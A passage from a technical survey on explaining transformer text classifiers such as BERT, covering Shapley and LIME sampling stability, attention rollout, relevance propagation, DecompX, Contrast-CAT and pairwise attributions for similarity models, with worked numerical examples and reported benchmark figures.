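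When BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the user must also choose whether to hide the pieces separately or together. Suppose the tokenizer splits "overlong" in two and the model recognizes the word from either half. The probability of "positive" is 0.2 with both halves or just one, and 0.6 with neither. Occlusion by piece gives each half a score of zero, so the word seems irrelevant, and adding the scores doesn't help because the sum is still zero. Shapley gives each half −0.2. Hiding the whole word gives it −0.4, which is what most readers would want to know. Grouping the pieces also reduces the number of features and therefore the amount of computation.

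The original version of LIME represents a review as a bag of words, so it removes all occurrences of "not" together and gives them a single score, even if one negates praise and another negates a complaint.

### How much the scores vary between runs

The last choice is the number of samples, which affects whether a user gets the same explanation twice. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports running LIME 100 times on one newsgroup post and selecting three words each time. The paper lists three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, the size of the neighbourhood, and differences between inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the proximity weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but a narrow kernel may make it less robust, because few of the masked copies then have much influence on the fit.

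Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed measurements for encoders in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They explained a fine-tuned BERT's predictions for 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They hid tokens by replacing them with [PAD] and repeated each explanation with five random seeds. The rank correlation below compares the token rankings from two runs on the same text and is 1 if they are identical. The overlap is the average number of tokens that two runs shared in their top five.

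| Method | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: overlap | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| 25 sampled orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

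Yang and colleagues found that earlier work typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 masks. With 200 masks, two explanations of the same model's prediction for the same Yelp text shared about one of their top five tokens, which makes either explanation close to useless for picking out important words.

This is partly because 25 masks give only 25 equations for the 200 unknown scores of a 200-token text, so many different sets of scores fit equally well. Yang and colleagues add that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on a text classifier, and a small sample may miss the combinations that matter. Stability was worse for longer texts and had already dropped noticeably at 20 tokens.

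They also warn against judging stability by the average squared difference between scores. With 25 masks on Yelp, this difference rounded to 0.00 even though the two rankings were almost unrelated.

It is less clear which estimator is better. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* claims that KernelSHAP needs fewer model calls than sampling for similar accuracy, and the 2016 paper illustrates this advantage with decision trees. On a 200-token Yelp review, sampling 25 orders takes about 5,000 calls, while KernelSHAP uses 8,000 masks. Sampling still gave a more stable overall ranking on average. KernelSHAP had the more stable top five on both datasets, so people who only look at the highlighted words may prefer it. With either estimator, an explanation took one and a half to three minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor.

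Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this computation with an amortized model, which predicts the scores directly. They computed reference scores from 25 sampled orders for a large set of texts, then trained a second BERT on them to output a score for every token. This model explains a new text in less than 50 milliseconds and always gives the same text the same scores.

On Yelp, the amortized model's predicted scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reference scores, against 0.51 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks. On MNLI, the correlation was 0.42, against 0.60 for KernelSHAP. In the same study, sampling three orders reached 0.60 on Yelp, and sampling two reached 0.41 on MNLI, so the amortized model is about as accurate as sampling two or three orders. For a 200-token text, it replaces 400 to 600 model calls with one.

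Training an amortized model also takes a lot of computation. About 5,000 texts were enough for good results on Yelp, but at 184 seconds each, the reference scores alone would take almost eleven days on one processor, and each new classifier needs a new set. A trained model gives the same explanation each time it is run on a text, but that explanation still depends partly on the random seed used in training. Two amortized models trained on the same Yelp data with different seeds agreed with a correlation of 0.76.

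### Can an attention model be additive?

More samples give a better estimate of the best linear surrogate, but even the best one may still approximate the model poorly. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that this should be expected for transformers because of how attention works.

Their proof concerns the difference between the two logits, also known as the log odds. An additive model has the form

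F(t) = b + Σ_i w_i(t_i)

where each token contributes a weight that may depend on its position. Consider a text made up only of the word "perfect", repeated k times. Without position embeddings, all the copies have the same query, key and value vectors, so each gets an attention weight of 1/k. The head outputs the average of k identical value vectors, which is that same vector whatever k is. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input for one copy as for thirty. Its outputs are again identical at every position, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

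The model's output is therefore the same for any number of copies. An additive model's output changes by the weight of "perfect" with each added copy, unless that weight is zero. The only exceptions are trivial models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof leaves out two features of BERT. Position embeddings make the copies differ, and a [CLS] token at the front also takes some of the attention, so two copies together get a larger share than one. Leemann and colleagues treat [CLS] as an ordinary token and argue that a network of realistic size could not use position embeddings to undo the averaging for every possible text. They rely on experiments to show that the result carries over to ordinary models.

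One experiment trained BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and simple fully connected networks on texts generated from ten words with fixed weights, so that the true log odds were the sum of the weights. The models were then tested on repetitions of "perfect". The outputs of the fully connected networks followed the rising sum fairly well, while those of the transformers stayed almost flat. A text containing only "perfect" is unusual, since the word made up only one in twenty words in training, but the fully connected networks faced the same difficulty.

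A four-layer BERT gives a more direct counterexample:

| Input | Log odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

The first two rows imply that "perfect" in second position adds nothing. An additive model would therefore give "worst perfect" the same score as "worst", −2.6. BERT gives it 0.0, close to the average of the two words' scores.

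The result mainly undermines a common reading of the scores, that removing a word with a score of 0.3 will lower the output by 0.3. It does not show that every linear surrogate must fail. The proof compares texts of different lengths, whereas replacing words with [MASK] keeps the length fixed. At a fixed length n, a head that attends equally to all positions outputs the sum of the value vectors divided by n, which is additive. LIME is also meant to be accurate only near one input, and Shapley values are well defined for any model, additive or not.

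### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages, as attention does. They call it SLALOM, and it gives every token a value v and an importance s:

F(t) = Σ_i α_i · v(t_i), with α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

SLALOM gives each token a value, which is the output the token would produce alone, and an importance, which determines the token's share of the average. If "perfect" has a value of 2.5, "worst" has a value of −2.6, and their importances are equal, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's output of 0.0.

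In principle, SLALOM needs only 2n − 1 model calls for a text with n different tokens, or 39 for 20 tokens and 399 for 200. Calls on single tokens give the values, and calls on pairs give the importances. This method was numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to 5,000 samples instead. A fast version uses random pairs of tokens from the text. A more accurate version deletes up to five random tokens from the full text.

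Three surrogates were fitted to the same outputs of a 12-layer BERT trained on the ten-word data. The mean squared error was 0.19 for SLALOM, 0.45 for a linear model and 0.51 for an additive model with position-dependent weights. The data followed a linear rule, so SLALOM's advantage came from how BERT had learned the rule.

In a test on real reviews, up to ten random tokens were removed and each explanation was used to predict the change in output. The accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than its closest competitor. Some of that gain may come from the samples, since this version learns from texts with a few deletions, like those in the test, while LIME's usual samples hide much more of the text. The encoders were small, with two layers for the IMDB film reviews and six for Yelp.

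SLALOM is fairly fast for a surrogate method. With 5,000 samples, its fast version took 2.0 seconds per explanation and its accurate version took 3.8, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP. Integrated gradients took 0.02 seconds.

The accurate version had mixed results on deletion tests, where higher scores are better. For BERT on IMDB, it scored 0.901, against 0.881 for SHAP and 0.875 for LIME. On Yelp it scored only 0.667, behind SHAP at 0.859 and LIME at 0.797, while the fast version scored 0.863. Evidently, a method that predicts the effects of small edits well does not necessarily rank the words well.

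This may be partly due to how Leemann and colleagues combine the two scores into a ranking. They multiply the value by exp(s), but a token's effect in a weighted average depends on α_i · (v_i − F), where v_i − F is the difference between its value and the output for the whole text. In a review with log odds of 2, a mildly positive word with a value of 1 lowers the average, but their formula still counts it as evidence for "positive".

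SLALOM also fails on "not bad". In log odds, "not" alone scores −0.41 and "bad" alone scores −2.20. Because SLALOM averages these values, it has to score the phrase between −2.20 and −0.41, but the classifier scores it +0.85. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method scores single tokens and does not cover the meaning of phrases.

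## Attention weights and relevance propagation

An encoder computes attention weights for every prediction, so anyone with access to the model can read them without extra computation. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a token is important to the prediction, though it is easy to assume so. Heat maps of attention became popular early on, but doubts about them led to methods that trace each token's contribution through more of the network.

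### Raw attention and rollout

The simplest version averages the last layer's attention weights over its twelve heads and scores each token by the average weight from [CLS] to that token. As with Grad-CAM, a high score at a late layer doesn't necessarily mean that the word at that position mattered, because earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens.

The weights also don't depend on which class the user wants to explain, so the heat map for "positive" is the same as the one for "negative". In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) ranked the tokens of each text for two different classes. For raw attention on BERT, the two rankings had a correlation of 1.00 on all four datasets.

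Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input tokens. Let A_l be the matrix of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the heads, with one row for each token that the layer updates. Rollout averages this matrix with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results across all L layers:

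B_l = 0.5 · A_l + 0.5 · I

R = B_L · … · B_2 · B_1

The scores are in the row of R that belongs to [CLS].

Suppose a two-layer model reads [CLS], "not" and "bad". In layer 1, every token gives a weight of 0.2 to [CLS], 0.6 to "not" and 0.2 to "bad". In layer 2, [CLS] gives 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to "not" and 0.6 to "bad", so raw attention from the last layer ranks "bad" far above "not". After averaging with the identity, the layer 2 row is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). "Not" can now reach the final [CLS] vector through three positions:

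- through [CLS]: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- through its own position: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- through "bad": 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

These add up to 0.35, while the same calculation gives "bad" 0.25. Rollout reverses the order because [CLS] had already taken in much of "not" in layer 1.

Abnar and Zuidema mainly tested a small six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the attention scores with scores from a form of occlusion that replaces each token with an unknown-word token. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For raw attention in the first layer, before much information has mixed between tokens, it was 0.69.

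The improvement was much smaller on DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2. On 100 sentences, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow, reached 0.14. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as propagation under the method's own approximation, which may differ from what happens to the model's internal vectors.

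### What the weights leave out

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight, so the token's contribution depends on the vector's length as well as the weight. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A second token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. A heat map of the weights would show the first token as nine times as important as the second, though it contributes less than half as much.

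In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) scored each token by the length of its attention-weighted vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They applied this norm-based analysis to pre-trained BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT gives the separator token, [SEP], very large attention weights, and that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions.

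The vector lengths explain this. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so large weights tend to fall on short vectors and the two cancel out. A head that gives most of its weight to [SEP] therefore probably has almost no effect. The correlation was weaker for other tokens, at −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for the rest.

The residual connection changes the picture even more. In a follow-up, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of the whole attention block into one vector per input token. They could do this exactly because layer normalization divides every part by the same number once the spread of the full vector is known. They then measured how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens:

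| What the calculation includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights averaged with the identity, as in rollout | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout thus mixes the tokens much too quickly. If we treat these ratios as shares, a BERT layer keeps about 81% of a token's own vector. After twelve layers, the direct path alone would retain 0.81^12, or 8%, of the original vector, compared with 0.02% under rollout's assumption that each layer keeps half.

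Vector length has its own weaknesses as a measure of importance. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the output layer's result. The 2021 analysis also leaves out the feed-forward network in each layer.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced value zeroing, which sets one token's value vectors to zero in all the heads of a layer and leaves the queries and keys unchanged. The token keeps its share of the attention but contributes nothing to the output of attention. The method then recomputes the rest of the layer and measures the cosine distance between another token's original and new output vectors. A large distance means that the other token depended on the one with the zeroed values.

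Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where only "pictures" determines that the missing word is "do" rather than "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so it presumably used that word. Raw attention identified the deciding words less well than random scores. Vector lengths did much better, but adding the residual connection and layer normalization to the calculation made BERT seem unable to use the deciding words at all. Value zeroing, which covers the entire layer, identified them again. Evidently, a more complete calculation can give a worse answer if it still omits an important part of the layer.

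The inventors of value zeroing made these comparisons, which concern how one layer builds one vector. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses the method to trace which words influence a target word at each layer. Explaining a classifier's label also requires a rule for combining the layers and a measure of whether the change in a vector affects the label.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

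Most of this work followed a dispute that began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). One of their premises was that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance if they explain a prediction. They found only weak correlations with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. This result is suggestive, but the comparison treats the other measures as a standard, and they often disagree with each other too.

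The other premise was that different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of trained models and often saw little change in the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged, and often found some. They argued that if two quite different heat maps fit the same prediction, neither can be "the" explanation.

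Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this standard is too strict, because a prediction may have several adequate explanations and finding a second one doesn't refute the first. They also objected that the search had picked attention weights separately for each input, whereas a trained model produces all its attention weights from one set of parameters. They partly succeeded in training entire models to make similar predictions with different attention. But the original weights were more useful than these alternatives for guiding a simpler classifier, which suggests that the original weights carried real information about the words.

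Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights for all words, and on some datasets the classifier did about as well. Experiments on those datasets can show little about whether attention explains a model's predictions, because learned attention barely helps with the task.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests whether large attention weights mark what matters to a model's decision. If they do, setting the largest weights to zero first should change the decision sooner than starting with other weights. Serrano and Smith found that changing the decision this way often took many removals, and that removing weights in an order based on gradients usually took fewer. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

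In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova asked what an explanation is for. A user who wants to know which input words led to a prediction can use gradients, occlusion or relevance propagation, which all relate the input to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step of the computation in between. Their argument does not depend on an experiment or a particular architecture.

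The experiments in the other three papers mainly used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and use attention to combine the resulting vectors shortly before the output. BERT has 144 attention heads across twelve layers, with residual connections that bypass them. We therefore can't infer much about BERT from how often shuffling the attention weights leaves a recurrent classifier's output unchanged. The papers' reasoning still applies to BERT, however: a weight applies to a vector that already mixes several words, one prediction can have more than one explanation, and a weight in the middle of the network doesn't measure an effect on the output.

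The evidence from encoders supports the critics of using raw attention to explain a label. Attention weights were almost uncorrelated with gradients on DistilBERT, did worse than chance at identifying the words that decided BERT's predictions, and can't distinguish one class from another. These results are compatible with Wiegreffe and Pinter's more modest claim that attention contains some useful information.

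Attention weights may contain useful information that has nothing to do with the model's prediction. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict which words people would highlight, using only the attention weights from BERT's last layer. For each token, the network receives the weight from [CLS] to the token in each of the twelve heads, and the weight from the token to [CLS]. Mihaila measured agreement with human highlights by the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and extra words. On hate-speech posts, a version using only the weights from the token to [CLS] reached 0.503, compared with 0.362 for raw attention.

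In the last layer, the attention weights from other tokens to [CLS] affect only those tokens' final vectors, which the classifier discards. These weights help predict what people would highlight, but they can't have influenced the label, so a heat map based on them can be plausible without being faithful to how the model chose the label.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts at the output and works backwards. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for image classifiers. The method takes the logit for the class in question, calls it relevance, and distributes it over the units of the layer below, then over the layer below that, until it arrives at the input tokens. A conservation rule keeps the total the same throughout:

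Σ_i R_i (one layer) = Σ_j R_j (the layer above) = f(x)

Integrated gradients satisfies a similar condition, completeness, but only for the final scores. LRP aims to satisfy it at every step.

For a unit that adds up inputs a_i multiplied by weights w_i, the basic rule divides its relevance R in proportion to what each input contributed:

R_i = R · a_i w_i / Σ_k a_k w_k

Suppose a unit's inputs are 2 and 1, with weights 1.5 and 1. They contribute 3 and 1, so the unit's output is 4. If the unit's relevance is 2, the inputs receive 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 and 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

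Relevance scores can become very large when contributions have opposite signs. If the weight of the second input is −2, the contributions are 3 and −2 and the output is 1. The inputs now receive 6 and −4, which still add up to 2 but are much larger in magnitude than the relevance being distributed. As the output approaches zero, these numbers grow without limit. Developers often add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, but some relevance is then lost. With an exaggerated constant of 1, the inputs would receive 3 and −2, and half of the total would be lost.

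In a network made only of such sums and ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. Transformers also contain layer normalization and attention, for which gradient times input doesn't conserve the total.

### Why transformers break conservation

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). The vector (6, 2) also becomes (1, −1), because doubling the input doubles both the deviations and the standard deviation. Scaling the input up or down therefore doesn't change the output. The gradient-times-input scores add up to the effect of such scaling, so their total here is zero. If the logit were the first coordinate of the output, which is 1, the scores should have added up to 1.

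BERT normalizes the sum of a token's word, position and segment embeddings before the first layer. Gradient times input on this sum would therefore be almost exactly zero for every token. The method still gives usable scores because software usually multiplies the gradient by the word embedding alone.

Attention has the opposite problem, because a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2. The derivative is 4 with respect to the weight and 0.5 with respect to the value, so gradient times input assigns 2 to each, for a total of 4, twice the output. The weight's share then passes back through the softmax, the formula that turns queries and keys into weights, which changes the total again.

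In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali and colleagues repair both steps by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first coordinate of the normalized vector is (x₁ − x₂)/2. For the input (3, 1), the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which correctly add up to the output, 1. In the attention example, the value receives the full 2 and the weight receives nothing. The calculation is simple because it is gradient times input with the gradient blocked at the attention weights and the standard deviation.

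A word can influence a prediction by changing how much attention the model gives to another word, but relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constants assigns it no relevance for that effect. In "not a dull moment", for example, "not" may matter partly because it changes how much weight later layers give to "dull".

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, does give such credit. It splits the relevance of a product equally, so the weight and the value in the example each receive 1. It then uses a first-order approximation of the softmax to pass the weight's half to the queries and keys that produced it. For layer normalization, AttnLRP passes each coordinate's relevance straight through the division by the standard deviation. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on the generative models Llama 2 and Mixtral, on Flan-T5, and on vision transformers, so their results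 don't show how well it works on BERT classifiers.

Han and colleagues tested older forms of LRP on BERT. LRP applied through the entire model did worse than raw attention on all five datasets in a deletion test. Stopping at the last layer improved the results, but the scores barely depended on the class, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 between classes. Han and colleagues did not test either repaired version of LRP.

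Similar names can refer to different variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Han and colleagues use "Full LRP" for propagation through the whole model, but Mihaila uses "FullLRP" for a variant that stops at the last transformer block. Comparing published LRP scores therefore requires checking which rules the software applied and how far back it propagated relevance.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) also used the method of Ali and colleagues in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. They showed 136 people answers to reading-comprehension questions, with different kinds of explanation. Participants found heat maps made by people more helpful than those from this form of LRP or from integrated gradients, which is a finding about plausibility.

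### DecompX

DecompX works in the other direction. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, divide the vector at every position into parts, one for each input token, and carry these parts forward to the output without merging them. If h_i is the vector at position i, then

h_i = Σ_k h_i←k

where h_i←k is the part that came from input token k. Before the first layer, each vector consists entirely of its own token's part.

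An attention head with fixed weights forms weighted sums of the parts, and the residual connection adds the earlier parts back in. Layer normalization then divides all of them by the same standard deviation. These steps are exact once the model has computed the attention weights and the standard deviation.

The feed-forward network is harder to decompose because it contains a nonlinear function, which is GELU in BERT. DecompX multiplies each part of the input by the ratio of the function's output to its input. Suppose a coordinate has the value 2, of which 3 came from "not" and −1 from "dull". GELU turns 2 into 1.95, a ratio of 0.977, so the parts become 2.93 and −0.98. They still add up to 1.95, but GELU itself doesn't determine how to divide its output between them.

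At the end, the output layer turns each part of the [CLS] vector into a contribution to the logit. These contributions avoid the weaknesses of vector length because they have a sign, depend on the class, and allow for cancellation. The method needs much more memory, however. For a text of 200 tokens, each layer has to keep 200 parts at each of 200 positions, or 40,000 vectors instead of 200.

DecompX and the repaired LRP both replace the network with a linear one that gives the same output for the given text. If they use the same replacement, DecompX, which carries contributions forward, and LRP, which carries relevance backward, produce the same scores except for how they assign bias terms. Like the method of Ali and colleagues, DecompX gives a word no credit for directing attention to other words.

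Modarressi and colleagues report that their method, DecompX, consistently beat gradient-based and vector-based methods in standard faithfulness tests. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) ran an outside comparison in *Normalized AOPC*. They tested eight methods, including last-layer attention, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They also named DecompX the best method on 1,000 Yelp reviews.

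The deletion test used by Edin and colleagues has a scale from 0, for the worst possible order of removing tokens, to 1, for the best. DecompX scored 0.75 for a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB, but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same data. They found that every method did considerably worse on this RoBERTa model. They suspect that it processes text in a way that conflicts with the methods' assumptions, but they did not examine its internals.

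### Activation-based methods and Contrast-CAT

Activation-based methods combine a token's internal vectors with gradients, as Grad-CAM does. CAT, by Qiang and colleagues (2022), takes the dot product of a token's vector and its gradient and combines the results across layers. Their AttCAT also multiplies the result by the attention the token receives. TIS, by Englebert and colleagues (2023), clusters the internal vectors, uses the clusters to choose sets of tokens to mask, and measures the change in the output.

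Han and colleagues argue that the vectors also contain features unrelated to the class, which distort the scores. Their method, Contrast-CAT, subtracts the vectors of a reference text for which the model gives the class a probability below 0.001:

score_i = Σ_l a_i · [g_i · (h_i − r_i)]

The sum runs over the layers. In each layer, h_i is the token's vector, r_i is the reference vector at the same position, g_i is the gradient, and a_i is the average attention that the token receives. If h_i is (2, 3), r_i is (0, 3) and g_i is (0.5, 0.2), the dot product of h_i − r_i and g_i is 1.0. The second coordinate drops out because it is the same in h_i and r_i. Without the reference, the dot product would be 1.6.

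To explain why BERT classified "It is very slow" as negative, Contrast-CAT uses positive reviews such as "Exhilarating, funny and fun" as references. It pairs words arbitrarily by position, so it subtracts the vector of the reference's third word from that of "very", whatever that third word is. Contrast-CAT therefore computes 30 heat maps with different references, runs a deletion test on each, and averages those that score at least one standard deviation above the mean.

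Han and colleagues compared their method with eleven others on BERT. The scores below summarize how far the predicted probability falls as the test removes the highest-scored 10% to 90% of tokens, so higher is better. The last row shows what happens when a ranking is reversed, as explained below.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
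| Rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| LRP, whole model | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.310 | 0.233 |
| LRP, last layer | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.400 | 0.364 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TIS | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| The same, with the ranking reversed | 0.707 | 0.660 | 0.681 | 0.709 |

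Contrast-CAT also had the highest scores on every dataset with DistilBERT and RoBERTa, but the order of the other methods changed between the two models. AttCAT beat TIS on all four review datasets with DistilBERT and lost to it on all four with RoBERTa.

Much of Contrast-CAT's lead comes from its filter, which selects heat maps by a deletion test. The evaluation is also a deletion test, so the filter gives Contrast-CAT an advantage that none of the other methods had. Without the filter, its average over the four datasets falls from 0.696 to 0.556, compared with 0.534 for TIS. On these figures, subtracting a reference accounts for only a small part of the advantage over TIS, though the idea may well be sound.

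The results for attention times its gradient raise a further doubt. This method did very badly when the test removed the highest-scored tokens first. When the test removed the lowest-scored tokens first, the probability fell sharply, so the method had ranked the most important tokens lowest. Reversing its ranking swaps the two results. The reversed version beats Contrast-CAT on Amazon and SST-2 and averages 0.689 across the four datasets, almost the same as Contrast-CAT's 0.696.

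The most likely explanation is a sign convention. For example, the software may differentiate the model's error instead of the logit. With the opposite sign, a method that needs one forward and one backward pass would roughly match one that needs 30 references and a deletion test for each. Contrast-CAT takes 2.1 seconds per SST-2 sentence, and TIS takes 22.7.

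## Token pairs, concepts and learned features as units of explanation

The restaurant reviews "The food was good but the service was bad" and "The food was bad but the service was good" contain the same words, but a classifier that predicts star ratings should rate them differently if diners care more about food than service. A heat map would probably mark "good" as positive and "bad" as negative in both reviews, without showing what each word applies to.

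In a third review, a diner writes that the waiter brought extra bread before anyone asked. This praises the service, although no word in it means "good service". Scores for single words don't show how much such praise raises the predicted rating. Some methods therefore score pairs of tokens, concepts that people can name, or features that a second network extracts from inside the model.

### Scores for pairs of tokens

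Two tokens interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. With v as the model's output and S as the set of other words in place, the interaction is

Δ_ij(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

For "not bad", this is the pair term of 0.7 that no linear surrogate could express. In a longer text, the interaction depends on which other words are in place, so methods from game theory average over them. The Shapley interaction index, for example, is

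I_ij = (1/(L − 1)) Σ_S Δ_ij(S) / C(L − 2, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets of words that leave out both i and j.

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) also lists methods based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A second derivative measures how much the gradient for one input changes as another input changes. If f = x₁ · x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6, but gradient times input gives each input a score of 6, for a total of 12. The second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is 1, so multiplying it by both inputs gives the pair a score of 6, which matches the output.

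Pair scores are harder to compute and read than scores for single tokens. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs, and one of 200 tokens has 19,900. Pairs may not be enough, since the meaning of "not very good" depends on three words. A 200-token text has about 1.3 million triples.

### Why two texts are similar

The sentence encoders behind search systems compare two texts by the dot product or cosine of their vectors. A word's contribution to the similarity score therefore depends on the words in the other text, so explaining the score requires token pairs. For example, "coffee" in a query may raise the similarity to a document about espresso but not to one about tax.

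Suppose one could split each text's vector into parts, one per token. For "bad coffee", the parts might be (−1, 0) for "bad" and (0, 2) for "coffee". For "good espresso", they might be (1, 0) for "good" and (0, 1.5) for "espresso". Adding the parts gives the text vectors (−1, 2) and (1, 1.5), whose dot product is 2. The dot products of the individual parts are −1 for "bad" with "good", 3 for "coffee" with "espresso", and 0 for the other two pairs, which also add up to 2.

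Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, compute such parts with integrated gradients. They apply it to every coordinate of the text vector, so each token gets a vector of scores instead of a single score. They call the averaged matrices of derivatives integrated Jacobians. By completeness, the parts for text a add up to e(a) − e(r), where e is the encoder and r is the baseline input. The pair scores therefore add up to

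[e(a) − e(r)] · [e(b) − e(r)]

This equals the similarity e(a) · e(b) for all texts only if e(r) is zero. Möller and colleagues use a sequence of padding tokens as the baseline and subtract its vector from every text vector, so that e(r) becomes zero. They also replace the cosine with the dot product, because the cosine is undefined for a zero vector. Both changes alter the model's predictions, so the model has to be fine-tuned again.

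The best adjusted model had a rank correlation of 0.859 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.876 for the standard version. For a model built on plain RoBERTa, adjustment lowered the correlation from 0.861 to 0.777. In both cases, the explanation describes the adjusted model, not the one already in use. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a later approximation that works on unmodified models and reports that its scores correlate sufficiently with the exact ones.

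It is also hard to apply the exact method to the input words. In the best model, the scores for layer 9 summed to within about 0.005 of the prediction after 50 steps, but for layers below the seventh, the error had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. The usable scores in this model are therefore for vectors that already mix information from several words. The RoBERTa model had a smaller error at the input, about 0.01.

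In one example, the scores linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. Summarizing such matrices by their largest entries can be very misleading. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the predicted similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative scores often cancel. Möller and colleagues needed 78% of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5%.

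They argue that their scores are provably correct because they add up to the prediction, but completeness alone can't establish that.

BiLRP uses the same multiplication but gets the parts from layer-wise relevance propagation. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced it as a way of passing relevance backwards between pairs of neurons. In practice, the software runs relevance propagation once for each coordinate m of the text vector, for both texts, and computes

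R_ij = Σ_m R_i(m) · R_j(m)

where R_i(m) is the relevance of token i in the first text for coordinate m, and R_j(m) is the relevance of token j in the second. With 768 coordinates, this takes 1,536 backward passes, or about two minutes per pair of sentences on the 12 GB graphics card that Vasileiou and Eberle used. A search system could store the results for a document and reuse them for each new query.

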